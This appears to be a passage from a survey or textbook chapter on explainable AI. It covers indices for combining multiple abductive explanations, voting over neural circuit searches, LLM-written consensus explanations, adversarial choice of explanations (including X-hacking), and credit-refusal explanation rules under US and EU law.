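When no criterion singles out one explanation, a researcher can merge the candidates into a summary. Biradar and colleagues do this for input features by taking all the abductive explanations for an output and scoring each feature based on which of them contain it.

### Three scores from one list

Let $\mathcal M_i$ be the set of abductive explanations that contain feature $i$, and let $|S|$ be the number of features in explanation $S$. Biradar and colleagues define three scores, which they call indices.

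- The *Holler-Packel index* is the number of explanations that contain the feature: $h_i = |\mathcal M_i|$.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* gives less weight to larger explanations: $d_i = \sum_{S \in \mathcal M_i} 1/|S|$.
- The *responsibility index* uses only the smallest explanation that contains the feature: $r_i = \max_{S \in \mathcal M_i} 1/|S|$.

A feature that appears in no explanation scores 0 on every index. The loan applicant's explanations are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}, which give these scores.

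| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the three indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of requirements. All three lists require that a feature in no explanation scores 0 and that scores don't depend on how the features are numbered. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy *minimal monotonicity*, which means that a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it and can't fall when the feature gains explanations.

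These two indices differ in what the scores must add up to. The Deegan-Packel total is the number of explanations, which is 3 for the loan, while the Holler-Packel total is their combined size, which is 4. The combined size is the sum of the Holler-Packel scores written another way, so requiring the scores to add up to it comes close to assuming the answer.

The responsibility index must meet three other requirements. If one feature's smallest explanation is smaller than another's, the first feature can't score lower than the second. A feature whose only explanation is itself must score 1. The third requirement, *contraction*, is that when several features are merged into one, the merged feature can't score more than the sum of their separate scores. It must score exactly that sum if the merged features together are the smallest explanation for each of them. For example, age and purpose score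 one half each, and merging them creates a feature that is an explanation by itself and scores 1.

Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can satisfy minimal monotonicity and the two requirements common to all the lists while also making the scores always add up to 1, like shares of the credit. For example, under the OR rule, {1} is the only explanation at (1, 0), so feature 1 must score 1. At (1, 1), {2} is also an explanation, but feature 1 is in the same explanation as before and must still score 1. Feature 2 scores 1 by the same argument, so the total is 2.

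In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) independently proposed almost the same scores. Their *formal feature attribution* is the proportion of explanations that contain a feature, which equals the Holler-Packel index divided by the number of explanations. Their weighted version is the Deegan-Packel index divided by the same number. Biradar and colleagues say that the two pairs of scores correspond exactly, and corresponding scores do rank the features of any one output identically.

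The division matters when we compare outputs. The second loan applicant has only one explanation, {age, purpose}, so both features are necessary. Age has the same three index scores for both applicants (1, 1/2 and 1/2), but its formal feature attribution is 1/3 for the first applicant and 1 for the second. An attribution of 1 always means that a feature is necessary. The weighted scores always add up to 1, so they have to violate minimal monotonicity. Age has a weighted score of 1/6 for the first applicant and 1/2 for the second, although the same single explanation contains it in both cases.

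### Rankings that depend on the index

Suppose a model returns 1 when A is present with B or C, or when D is present. If all four are present, the explanations are {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}.

| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ranks above D by Holler-Packel, ties with it by Deegan-Packel and ranks below it by responsibility. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A is in more explanations, but D is enough by itself. None of them shows how to change the output, which requires removing D along with either A or both B and C. D is therefore part of every way to change the output, although the Holler-Packel index ranks A first.

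Counting explanations also gives a feature a higher score when it has many interchangeable partners. If A could pair with any of ten features instead of just B or C, it would score 10 by Holler-Packel and 5 by Deegan-Packel, while D would still score 1, even though the output would still require either A and one partner, or D. Responsibility would stay at 1/2 for A and 1 for D, but it depends only on the size of the smallest explanation containing the feature.

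The choice between the two counting indices may matter little in practice. Yu and colleagues found that their plain and weighted scores were almost identical after rescaling, as we would expect when the explanations of an output are all about the same size.

### What a score for each feature leaves out

Two outputs can have different explanations but the same scores. For example, one output might have the explanations {A, B} and {C, D}, and the other {A, C} and {B, D}. In both cases, every feature scores 1 by Holler-Packel, 1/2 by Deegan-Packel and 1/2 by responsibility. These indices can't be used to distinguish the two outputs, even though we calculated them from the complete lists of explanations. An earlier section showed that Shapley values can't be used to distinguish this pair of models either.

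A reader who sees only the scores can't tell which features work together, so they can't tell whether changing both A and B could change the output. The first output would stay the same because {C, D} is intact, but the second could change because each of its explanations contains a changed feature.

As with attribution maps, no other index that ignores the features' names would help. Scores for pairs of features would solve this case, because A and B appear together in one output's explanations and not in the other's. But pairs can fail too. Take these two lists:

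- {A, B, C}, {A, E, F}, {B, D, F}, {C, D, E}
- {D, E, F}, {B, C, D}, {A, C, E}, {A, B, F}

Every pair of features occurs equally often in both lists, but the lists have no explanation in common.

### Tests against LIME and SHAP

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on classifiers built to hide a bias. Each classifier first checks whether an input looks like real data. If it does, the classifier uses a sensitive feature such as race, and otherwise it uses harmless features. SHAP and LIME (a tool that fits a simple model to outputs near one input) both test altered inputs, many of which look unrealistic, so the outputs they collect come mostly from the harmless rule.

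The table shows how often each method ranked race first on the COMPAS data when the harmless rule used two artificial features. LIME and SHAP were each tested against an attack designed for that method.

| Attack | Tool under attack | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| on SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Responsibility looks best here, but it can rank several features first at once. In the attack on LIME, it also ranked each artificial feature first for 60.1% of inputs, compared with 15.7% for the two counting indices, so the counting indices distinguished race from these harmless features more clearly.

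The experiment is good evidence that abductive explanations resist this kind of attack, but it is weaker evidence for the value of combining them, because Biradar and colleagues didn't check how often a single abductive explanation would have revealed the bias.

Yu and colleagues compared formal feature attribution with LIME and SHAP on boosted trees (models that sum the outputs of many small decision trees) for 11 tabular datasets. The average rank correlation with formal feature attribution ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. They call the differences "errors", which assumes that formal feature attribution is the right measure of importance. A more cautious reading is that LIME and SHAP poorly reflect how often a feature appears in abductive explanations, which neither method was designed to estimate.

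### When the full list takes too long

The programs that list explanations can stop early, and the proportions in the partial list then serve as estimates. Yu and colleagues tried this on images shrunk to 100 pixels, for which they could also calculate the exact scores. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and the exact scores, averaged over 15 images per task.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | Partial list, 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
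|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 against 3 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, normal or pneumonia | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

There were no exact scores for full-size images of 784 pixels, so the scores from the two-hour list served as the reference. The ten-second estimates had rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.44 with these scores, and the one-hour estimates reached 0.87 to 0.92. This shows that the estimates stabilize, but not that they approach the exact scores. Some agreement is inevitable because the two-hour list includes everything in the earlier lists.

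A partial list isn't a random sample either. In the example with ten partners for A, a search might find all ten explanations that contain A before it finds {D}, and until then A would seem necessary. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by searching for contrastive explanations, which also turns up a varied set of abductive ones and so gives better early estimates. But searching for abductive explanations directly completes the list much sooner. On 75 images and short texts, exact scores took an average of 3,255 seconds with the direct search and 19,312 seconds with the contrastive search. A program that started with contrastive explanations and then switched took 3,510 seconds and also gave good early estimates.

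They also prove that calculating the exact proportions is *#P-hard*, even with a complete list of contrastive explanations that each contain only two features. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method, so there is probably no general shortcut.

### Intersection, majority and union

Some summaries return a set of features instead of scores. Three common ones amount to different cut-offs on formal feature attribution. The *intersection* keeps the features found in every explanation, a *majority vote* keeps those found in more than half, and the *union* keeps those found in at least one. For the explanations {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}, the three summaries give these sets:

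| Rule | Features kept | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | none | no |
| Majority vote | A | no |
| Union | A, B, C, D | yes, but not minimal |

No cut-off returns any of the three original explanations.

The intersection contains exactly the necessary features, and it is empty whenever two explanations share no features. It is sufficient only when there is one minimal explanation. If the intersection were sufficient, it would contain a minimal sufficient subset, and that subset would lie inside every explanation. Since the explanations are all minimal, each would have to equal that subset.

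Under the strict definition, the union of input subsets is always sufficient, because fixing more features can't change an output that is already guaranteed. The union is never minimal if there is more than one explanation, and it may be useless. For the first loan applicant, it contains all four features.

Two circuits that each work alone can fail when combined. In the six-component exclusive-or network from earlier sections, component 1 alone computes the right answer, $x_2$, and so do components 2 and 4 together. The union of these two circuits computes $x_2 \oplus x_2$, which is always 0. The union of all five minimal circuits works, because the extra components cancel out. A union of sufficient circuits is guaranteed to be sufficient only if adding components can never break a working circuit.

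### Voting over repeated circuit searches

Circuit researchers rarely have a complete list of circuits, so they count how often each edge appears in repeated searches. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats a search under different settings that an analyst might choose, then sorts the edges by frequency into core, contingent and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes. The experiments cover only short factual prompts and models with 1–2 billion parameters.

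*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed that performance depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in to be kept. In its word-copying experiments, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions nearly matched the full circuits in every model except the smallest, while the edges common to all five fell well short. The same happened when the models had to choose between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. There, the edges found in at least three conditions kept between 99.6% and 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average, depending on the model, while those common to all five did much worse.

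Bayat Makou and colleagues also combined circuits from repeated searches under the same condition, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. It isn't clear how they combined them, because they attribute the gain to a majority vote in the text but to "union circuits" in a summary table. A union contains at least as many edges as any of its members, so some of the gain could come from size alone. The researchers recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in two or more of the resulting circuits. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or nearly ten hours each, so this is practical for small models but would take a lot of compute for large ones.

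Voting makes sense in the Pythia study because the circuits transferred well between conditions and seemed to be noisy versions of one mechanism. Voting would be misleading if the model had separate routes. If a search found one route 60% of the time and another 40%, the majority vote would return the first and omit the second. If there were three equally common routes that shared no edges, it would return nothing.

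*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a reason to check whether circuits share a mechanism before voting over them. It compares circuits found under different analytic choices from published work and reports that what the circuits do is almost uncorrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.0146. At a fixed size, the circuits' edges were still more stable than those of random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, but if the result holds more widely, a vote over such circuits would mix different mechanisms instead of removing noise.

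A stable summary doesn't settle the question either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if the chance of selecting it under random deletions is above a threshold, and otherwise makes no claim about it. Across 40 random seeds on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the resulting circuits overlapped by 97.3% on average. But a high threshold would also give a stable result for a model with two equally common routes, because it would leave out the components found in only one of them every time.

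### Keeping the alternatives

The simplest way to keep all the information is to list the explanations or join them into a formula. "Age and purpose, or credit score, or bank balance" is short and shows which features work together. Shitole and colleagues' diagrams of image patches do something similar for a few explanations at a time. But some of the decision trees in an earlier section had millions of explanations for one output, too many for a list or diagram to be useful.

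For the digit trees, the list of contrastive explanations is a better summary because it holds the same information as the abductive list and is usually short enough to read. The first loan applicant has two contrastive explanations, {age, credit score, bank balance} and {purpose, credit score, bank balance}, and the hitting-set relation lets us recover all three abductive explanations from them.

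Because of the #P-hardness result, a complete list of contrastive explanations may still not give a fast way to calculate how often each feature appears in the abductive explanations. The contrastive list can also be longer than the abductive one, for example when an output has many two-feature abductive explanations with no features in common.

### A consensus written by a language model

A language model can combine explanations written in ordinary language. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) describes RashomonLLM, a system that predicts outcomes, such as whether a customer will leave a bank, from tables of data. One agent writes an explanation of the patterns in labelled examples, a second uses it to make predictions, and a third studies the errors and revises the instructions for the next explanation. The system repeats this process with 50 starting prompts and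 hides a random fifth of the features at each step to encourage variety.

It then combines the results in three steps:

1. Split each explanation into single claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of leaving when the customer is new".
2. Group claims that mean the same thing, and count how many explanations make each one.
3. Keep the claims found in more than half of the explanations.

Li reports that the system's predictions were better than those of every rival tested.

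| Task | RashomonLLM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a bank (accuracy) | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Survival after a transplant (typical error, months) | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Clicks on live streams (accuracy) | 77.1% | 76.1% |

Combining explanations accounts for a small part of this performance. On the live-stream task, accuracy was 75.5% with one explanation, 76.5% with ten and 77.1% with 50, with no further improvement at 100. The content of the explanations mattered more, since accuracy fell to 71.1% when Li replaced them with irrelevant text of the same length. On artificial credit scores with a known formula, the system's ranking of four features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for SHAP applied to other models.

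These results show that the consensus contains useful information about the data. They are weaker evidence about why a model gave a particular output, because Li measures an explanation's faithfulness by how well it reflects the true relationship between features and outcomes. All the explanations for a task also come from the same underlying language model, so they may share its mistakes.

Li also considers whether the summary is just one more explanation, with the weaknesses of any other. This is a serious objection because Li's own theorem says that a simplified explanation can fail when the data change. Suppose that predictions based on an explanation are worse than the truth by an average loss of $\delta$ in some region of inputs. If new data put an extra share $\lambda$ of their weight on that region, the explanation's excess loss is at least

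$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for a small difference in loss on the original data.

Li gives two replies. First, the consensus comes from many independent explanations, so as the set grows, the region where the consensus is wrong shrinks and it takes a larger shift in the data to expose an error. Second, Li claims useful explanations only for data like the system's training data, whereas the theorem concerns data that have changed. Li also tested the system on data from after the training period, and accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.7%.

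The first reply is weaker than it sounds. Li measures a shift's size as the largest change it makes to any event's probability. If the region originally holds a share $p$ of the data, the shift in the theorem has size $\lambda(1-p)$. Shrinking the region from 20% of the data to 1% raises this from $0.8\lambda$ to $0.99\lambda$. So if $\delta$ stays the same, the shift needed to expose the error is only about a quarter larger.

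A majority vote can make the summary wrong in more places than any of the original explanations. Suppose three explanations share a general rule and each adds a different, correct exception. The vote keeps the rule and drops all three exceptions. The second reply is sound, but it leaves the summary with the same weakness as a single explanation. The test on later data is reassuring about ordinary changes over time, though it didn't target inputs where the summary was likely to be wrong.

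The majority rule also handles genuine alternatives badly. If a third of the explanations gave age and purpose as the reason for the loan, a third gave the credit score and a third gave the bank balance, no reason would appear in most of the explanations, so the summary would leave out all three.

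## Which explanation should be reported, and to whom?

Summaries of several explanations lose information, and a complete list can be too long to read, so anyone who reports an explanation has to leave something out. How much the omission matters depends on who will use the explanation and who chooses it.

### Is one adequate explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network, but they describe a pragmatic view on which this need not be a problem. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets someone predict the model, control it or make a better decision, even if other explanations exist. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

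Méloux and colleagues apply this view to a dispute about distributed alignment search, the method that trains a map between a network and an algorithm. Critics warned in 2023 that its interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant, so the explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanation still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states its goal. This resolution is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model, but the critics wanted to know what the model does when nobody intervenes, and they can't learn that from the fact that steering succeeds.

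The pragmatic view works best when the rival explanations agree on everything the user will ask. Physicists can prove such agreement in mechanics, but there is usually no such proof for two circuits, and the loan example shows that agreement can be limited. The explanation {age, purpose} correctly predicts that the first applicant would keep the loan with a lower credit score, but it doesn't predict what happens if the applicant drops the course. We therefore have to settle what the user is asking before we can judge whether one explanation is adequate.

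### Misleading by omission

Biradar and colleagues say the first loan applicant can infer from {age, purpose} only that these features played a big role. Even that may be too strong a conclusion, since the applicant could change both and still get the loan.

Leaving out an explanation can also hide a fault, such as a network treating the tennis player's shorts as sufficient for "tennis racket". Chockler and colleagues tested another network, ResNet50, and found that its confidence was higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either of two regions that included part of the racket (about 0.23). A developer who saw only one of the racket explanations would have no reason to suspect a problem. Reporting only the explanation with the highest confidence would show the shorts but leave out the racket.

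Every explanation leaves something out, but an omission misleads only when the reader draws a false conclusion from it, and one sentence can often prevent that. The bank could write, "Your age and purpose were enough for approval, and other facts about you would also have been enough." This doesn't list the alternatives, but it stops the applicant from assuming that the loan depends on the course. Adding more explanations can make things worse. Chockler and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier tool for returning thousands of explanations for one image, because with a low enough threshold almost any combination of patches passes.

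### When the explainer has an interest

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't contest, and it can usually find one without lying.

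Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with the German Credit dataset, which describes each person with 20 features. For one ordinary model, they found more than 100 *counterfactual explanations* per person, each a change to the person's data that would have reversed the decision. They also used a boosted-tree model to generate counterfactual explanations for a typical person, then tried them on a logistic regression that had made the same decision. Fewer than half also reversed the logistic regression's decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP maps could differ even where the predictions matched.

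The bank can also change an attribution map by choosing which group to compare the applicant with. Suppose a credit score is the sum of points for savings and points for years in the current job.

| | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 10 |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | 25 | 15 |
| Average for all applicants | 20 | 30 |

For a model that adds up points, the Shapley value of a feature is the applicant's points for that feature minus the comparison group's average. Compared with applicants who only just passed, the applicant loses 15 points on savings and 5 on years in the job, so savings look like the main reason. A comparison with all applicants is equally correct, but it gives losses of 10 and 20, so years in the job look like the main reason.

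Bordt and colleagues then consider an outside examiner. To check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to submit inputs and see the decisions. But an examiner who can do that can test the decisions for discrimination directly and ignore the bank's explanation. Access to the source code and training data would help the examiner detect manipulation, but it wouldn't show which of several valid explanations is correct.

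This argument is strong against attribution maps but weaker against claims of sufficiency. The bank can choose which sufficient subset to show, but it can't truthfully say that age alone was sufficient, and an examiner could refute that claim with one counterexample. Requiring the bank to disclose every minimal subset would remove its choice of subset, but not its choice of model. Bordt and colleagues also accept that the examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods. They care that the examiner designs the tests, so they mainly object to letting the interested party choose. They still recommend after-the-fact explanations for debugging and scientific discovery.

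### A person refused a loan

A refused applicant mostly needs to know what would change the decision. Take an 18-year-old who wants to buy a car and has a credit score of 600 and 10,000 in the bank. The rule from the earlier example refuses this loan, and the refusal has two minimal sufficient explanations:

- {age, credit score, bank balance}
- {purpose, credit score, bank balance}

Suppose the bank gives only the second. The applicant might reasonably enrol on a course and apply for an education loan, and the bank would refuse again because the applicant is not over 20. The explanation was true and sufficient, but following it wasted the applicant's time. The contrastive explanations are more useful here: {credit score}, {bank balance}, and {age, purpose} together. The bank could use them to advise the applicant that either a score above 700 or a balance above 50,000 would be enough, and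 that changing the purpose would help only after the applicant turns 21.

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but doesn't require this structure. The requirement is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any principal reason. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

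The commentary doesn't mention alternative sufficient reasons. The ban on leaving out a principal reason might require the bank to list all four features for the 18-year-old. But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A bare list of four factors would satisfy that rule without revealing that age and purpose have to change together.

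The commentary also leaves lenders some of the discretion that worries Bordt and colleagues, because it allows several methods for selecting reasons. One method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. In the table above, these two comparison groups put different reasons first. A lender could report both factors if there were only two, but with ten, the choice of group could determine which four the applicant sees.

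The CFPB had given more specific advice about complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons when the items didn't accurately or specifically identify why they had refused credit. In May 2025, it withdrew this circular and a related one from 2022, along with many other guidance documents. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes guidance as generally non-binding and leaves open reissuing some of it. The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but the main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes.

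Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that courts in the European Union had yet to settle how much explanation the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian court that referred the case noted that Dun & Bradstreet had later given the customer information suggesting very good credit standing.

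The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to such decisions have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the system does not relieve the company of this duty. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

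The Court doesn't mention alternative sufficient reasons either, but its reasoning comes closer to what the 18-year-old needs. It suggests that an adequate explanation of a credit profile could state to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This could show that changing the purpose alone would not change the result. But the judgment doesn't specify which changes a company must describe, so when a person has more than 100 counterfactual explanations, the company is still largely free to choose among them.

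### An auditor and a chosen model

A developer can also look for a model that produces a convenient explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the ones that give a significant result. Each decision in an X-hacked analysis can be defensible, and the explanation is accurate for the reported model, but hiding the search is deceptive.

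They tested how easy this is on 23 datasets with yes-or-no labels. For each one, they trained a standard random forest, found the feature with the highest average SHAP score, and looked for a model that was at least as accurate but didn't rank that feature in its top three. They first looked among the models produced by an ordinary hour-long automated search. This found no suitable model on about a third of the datasets. On a similar share, almost every more accurate model had different top features from the random forest, so nobody would need to cheat to get a different explanation.

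A directed search, which optimised for both accuracy and low importance of the chosen feature, was much faster. It found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, and within six minutes on 14 of those. On the breast cancer data, it took three seconds. Sharma and colleagues could also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. On heart disease data, several models more accurate than the random forest gave height the opposite relationship to the prediction.

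Sharma and colleagues ran the search for 12 hours on each of 92 features and found no defensible model for 20 of them. However, they define a defensible model as one that predicts at least as well as the random forest, so these failures may show only that the random forest was hard to match.

They trace the vulnerability to redundancy among features. In simulations, they could shift importance between two correlated features without losing accuracy, but this became harder as the features became noisier. They go too far in adding that, when all features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing the accuracy. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 when both are 1, 0.1 when both are 0, and 0.5 when they differ. No model can exceed 70% expected accuracy. The model that predicts $x_1$ reaches 70%, and so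 does the model that predicts $x_2$, but each ignores the other feature and so gives it a SHAP value of zero.

To detect X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor run a similar search and plot the explanations of many plausible models. A reported value far in the tail of that distribution would be suspicious. The auditor needs the data and a good idea of which models a reasonable analyst would try. An honest analyst can also end up in the tail. For example, someone who used the standard random forest would look suspicious on the datasets where nearly every better model disagreed with it. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

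The harm in selecting a model for its explanation depends on the claim the model is used to support. A researcher who uses a selected model to argue that height protects against heart disease misleads people about the world. A bank that searches for an accurate model with little reliance on race, and then uses it, is doing what Dong and Rudin recommend. The auditor should still test that bank's decisions, because a model that ignores race can depend heavily on a proxy for it. Asking how many models the bank tried and why it chose this one would also help.

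### An engineer who changes a model

Engineers who want to remove a behaviour need to find every route to it. An engineer who wanted the loan rule to refuse the first applicant would have to disable all three routes to approval. Disabling only the credit-score route would appear to have no effect. The same problem arises in language models with backup components.

Changing an answer can be easier, because one strong intervention may override everything else. This may help explain a surprising result in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023). Earlier researchers had located facts in language models by corrupting the input and finding which layer's original activations restored the right answer. They then edited the weights at those layers. Hase and colleagues found that this way of locating facts gave no useful guidance on which layer was best for replacing a fact. Edits could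 succeed even at layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

An edit that works is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores a fact, for the same reason that Yavuz's answer-flipping neurons needn't be the ones that produce the answer. Localisation can still be useful, though. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares ways of choosing which components to edit. When the question format changed, edits to components that look up facts held up better than edits to components chosen mainly for preserving the model's output. Editing the fact-lookup components also made it harder to retrain the models on the removed information.

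These results suggest different tests for replacing an answer and for removing a capability. An engineer who replaces an answer should check that the model also uses the new answer when responding to rephrased and related questions. Claiming to have removed a capability requires more evidence, because a surviving route may appear only with another prompt format or after a little retraining. Finding and deleting one faithful circuit is a reasonable first step, but the engineer should then search the edited model for another.

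### A scientist who claims a mechanism

A scientist can report that a circuit is sufficient without searching for alternatives. Saying that this circuit is how the model does the task is a stronger claim, so readers need to know which other circuits would have passed the same test. If a researcher tries several ablations and thresholds and then publishes only the most readable circuit, readers can't see that selection. Circuit research then has the same weakness as X-hacking, even if nobody intends to deceive.

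Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will settle the matter when several are sufficient. They question whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. They suggest testing explanations against several complementary criteria, as neuroscientists do, and accept that some questions may have no unique answer. In that case, a scientist can still report what the remaining explanations agree on and which experiment would distinguish between them.

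### What people do with several explanations

Some evidence suggests that seeing several explanations helps people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having more than one. Shitole and colleagues asked people to compare how hiding different parts of an image would affect a classifier. Those who saw structured attention graphs, which show several explanations together, answered more accurately than those who saw an ordinary attribution map. But the graphs also show how the classifier's confidence changes as patches are hidden, which is close to what participants had to judge, so the advantage could come from that information rather than from the number of explanations.

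Chockler and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people value multiple explanations, which give them more insight and more confidence in the classification. More confidence is an advantage only when it is justified. Five separate patches that all support a wrong label could easily make a user trust that label more. An explanation such as the tennis player's shorts ought to make a user less confident.

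*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested a way to reduce misplaced trust in a model. People tried to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help, and some also saw an explanation from a second model that had reached the opposite conclusion. The second explanation reduced overreliance on the first model without lowering people's overall accuracy. This is useful when good models disagree about the answer, but it may not help when one model has several explanations for the same answer, because none of them supports a different one.

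Extra explanations also take time to read. The CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help is a regulator's judgement about attention, not an experimental result. Researchers could test it with a simple experiment that shows one group a single reason for the loan, a second group the same reason with a note that others exist, and a third group all three reasons. They could ask each group whether the applicant could drop the course, and record the errors and the time taken. If the note prevented most of the errors, there would be little need to show the whole list.

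### What to report with an explanation

Most of what a reader needs fits in a few lines. The table gives examples for the first loan applicant and for Chen and colleagues' circuits that choose the right name in GPT-2 small.

| Item | Loan approval | Name task |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion and ablation | approval stays the same whatever values the other features take | the right name scores above the wrong one when all other edges pass on zero |
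| How the explanation was selected | first in a complete list | found by an optimiser with a penalty for reusing edges |
| Search for disjoint rivals | complete | repeated searches, not exhaustive |
| Number and overlap | three, with no shared features | two circuits that share 4.1% of their edges, compared with 1.9% expected by chance |
| Common to all | no features | 11 edges across 20 circuits |

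The researcher already knows the first two items, so reporting them takes no extra work. They matter most when the explainer has an interest in the result. A reader learns much more from "We chose the shortest of three" or "we tried 200 models and kept this one" than from the explanation alone.

Searching for alternative explanations takes more work, but one extra attempt is often feasible. Searching again with the first subset hidden, or with a penalty on the first circuit's edges, takes about as much work as the first search. If the second search finds nothing, the report should describe the method and how long the search ran, since an alternative may still exist. If nobody searched, stating "we did not search for alternatives" is enough to stop readers from assuming that there are none.

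The part that the explanations share needs to be tested separately. The 11 edges common to the name circuits work well by themselves, so they are worth reporting as a partial explanation. When the explanations share nothing, as in the loan example, the report should include that fact, along with the alternatives if there are few enough to read, because readers could otherwise conclude that no feature mattered.
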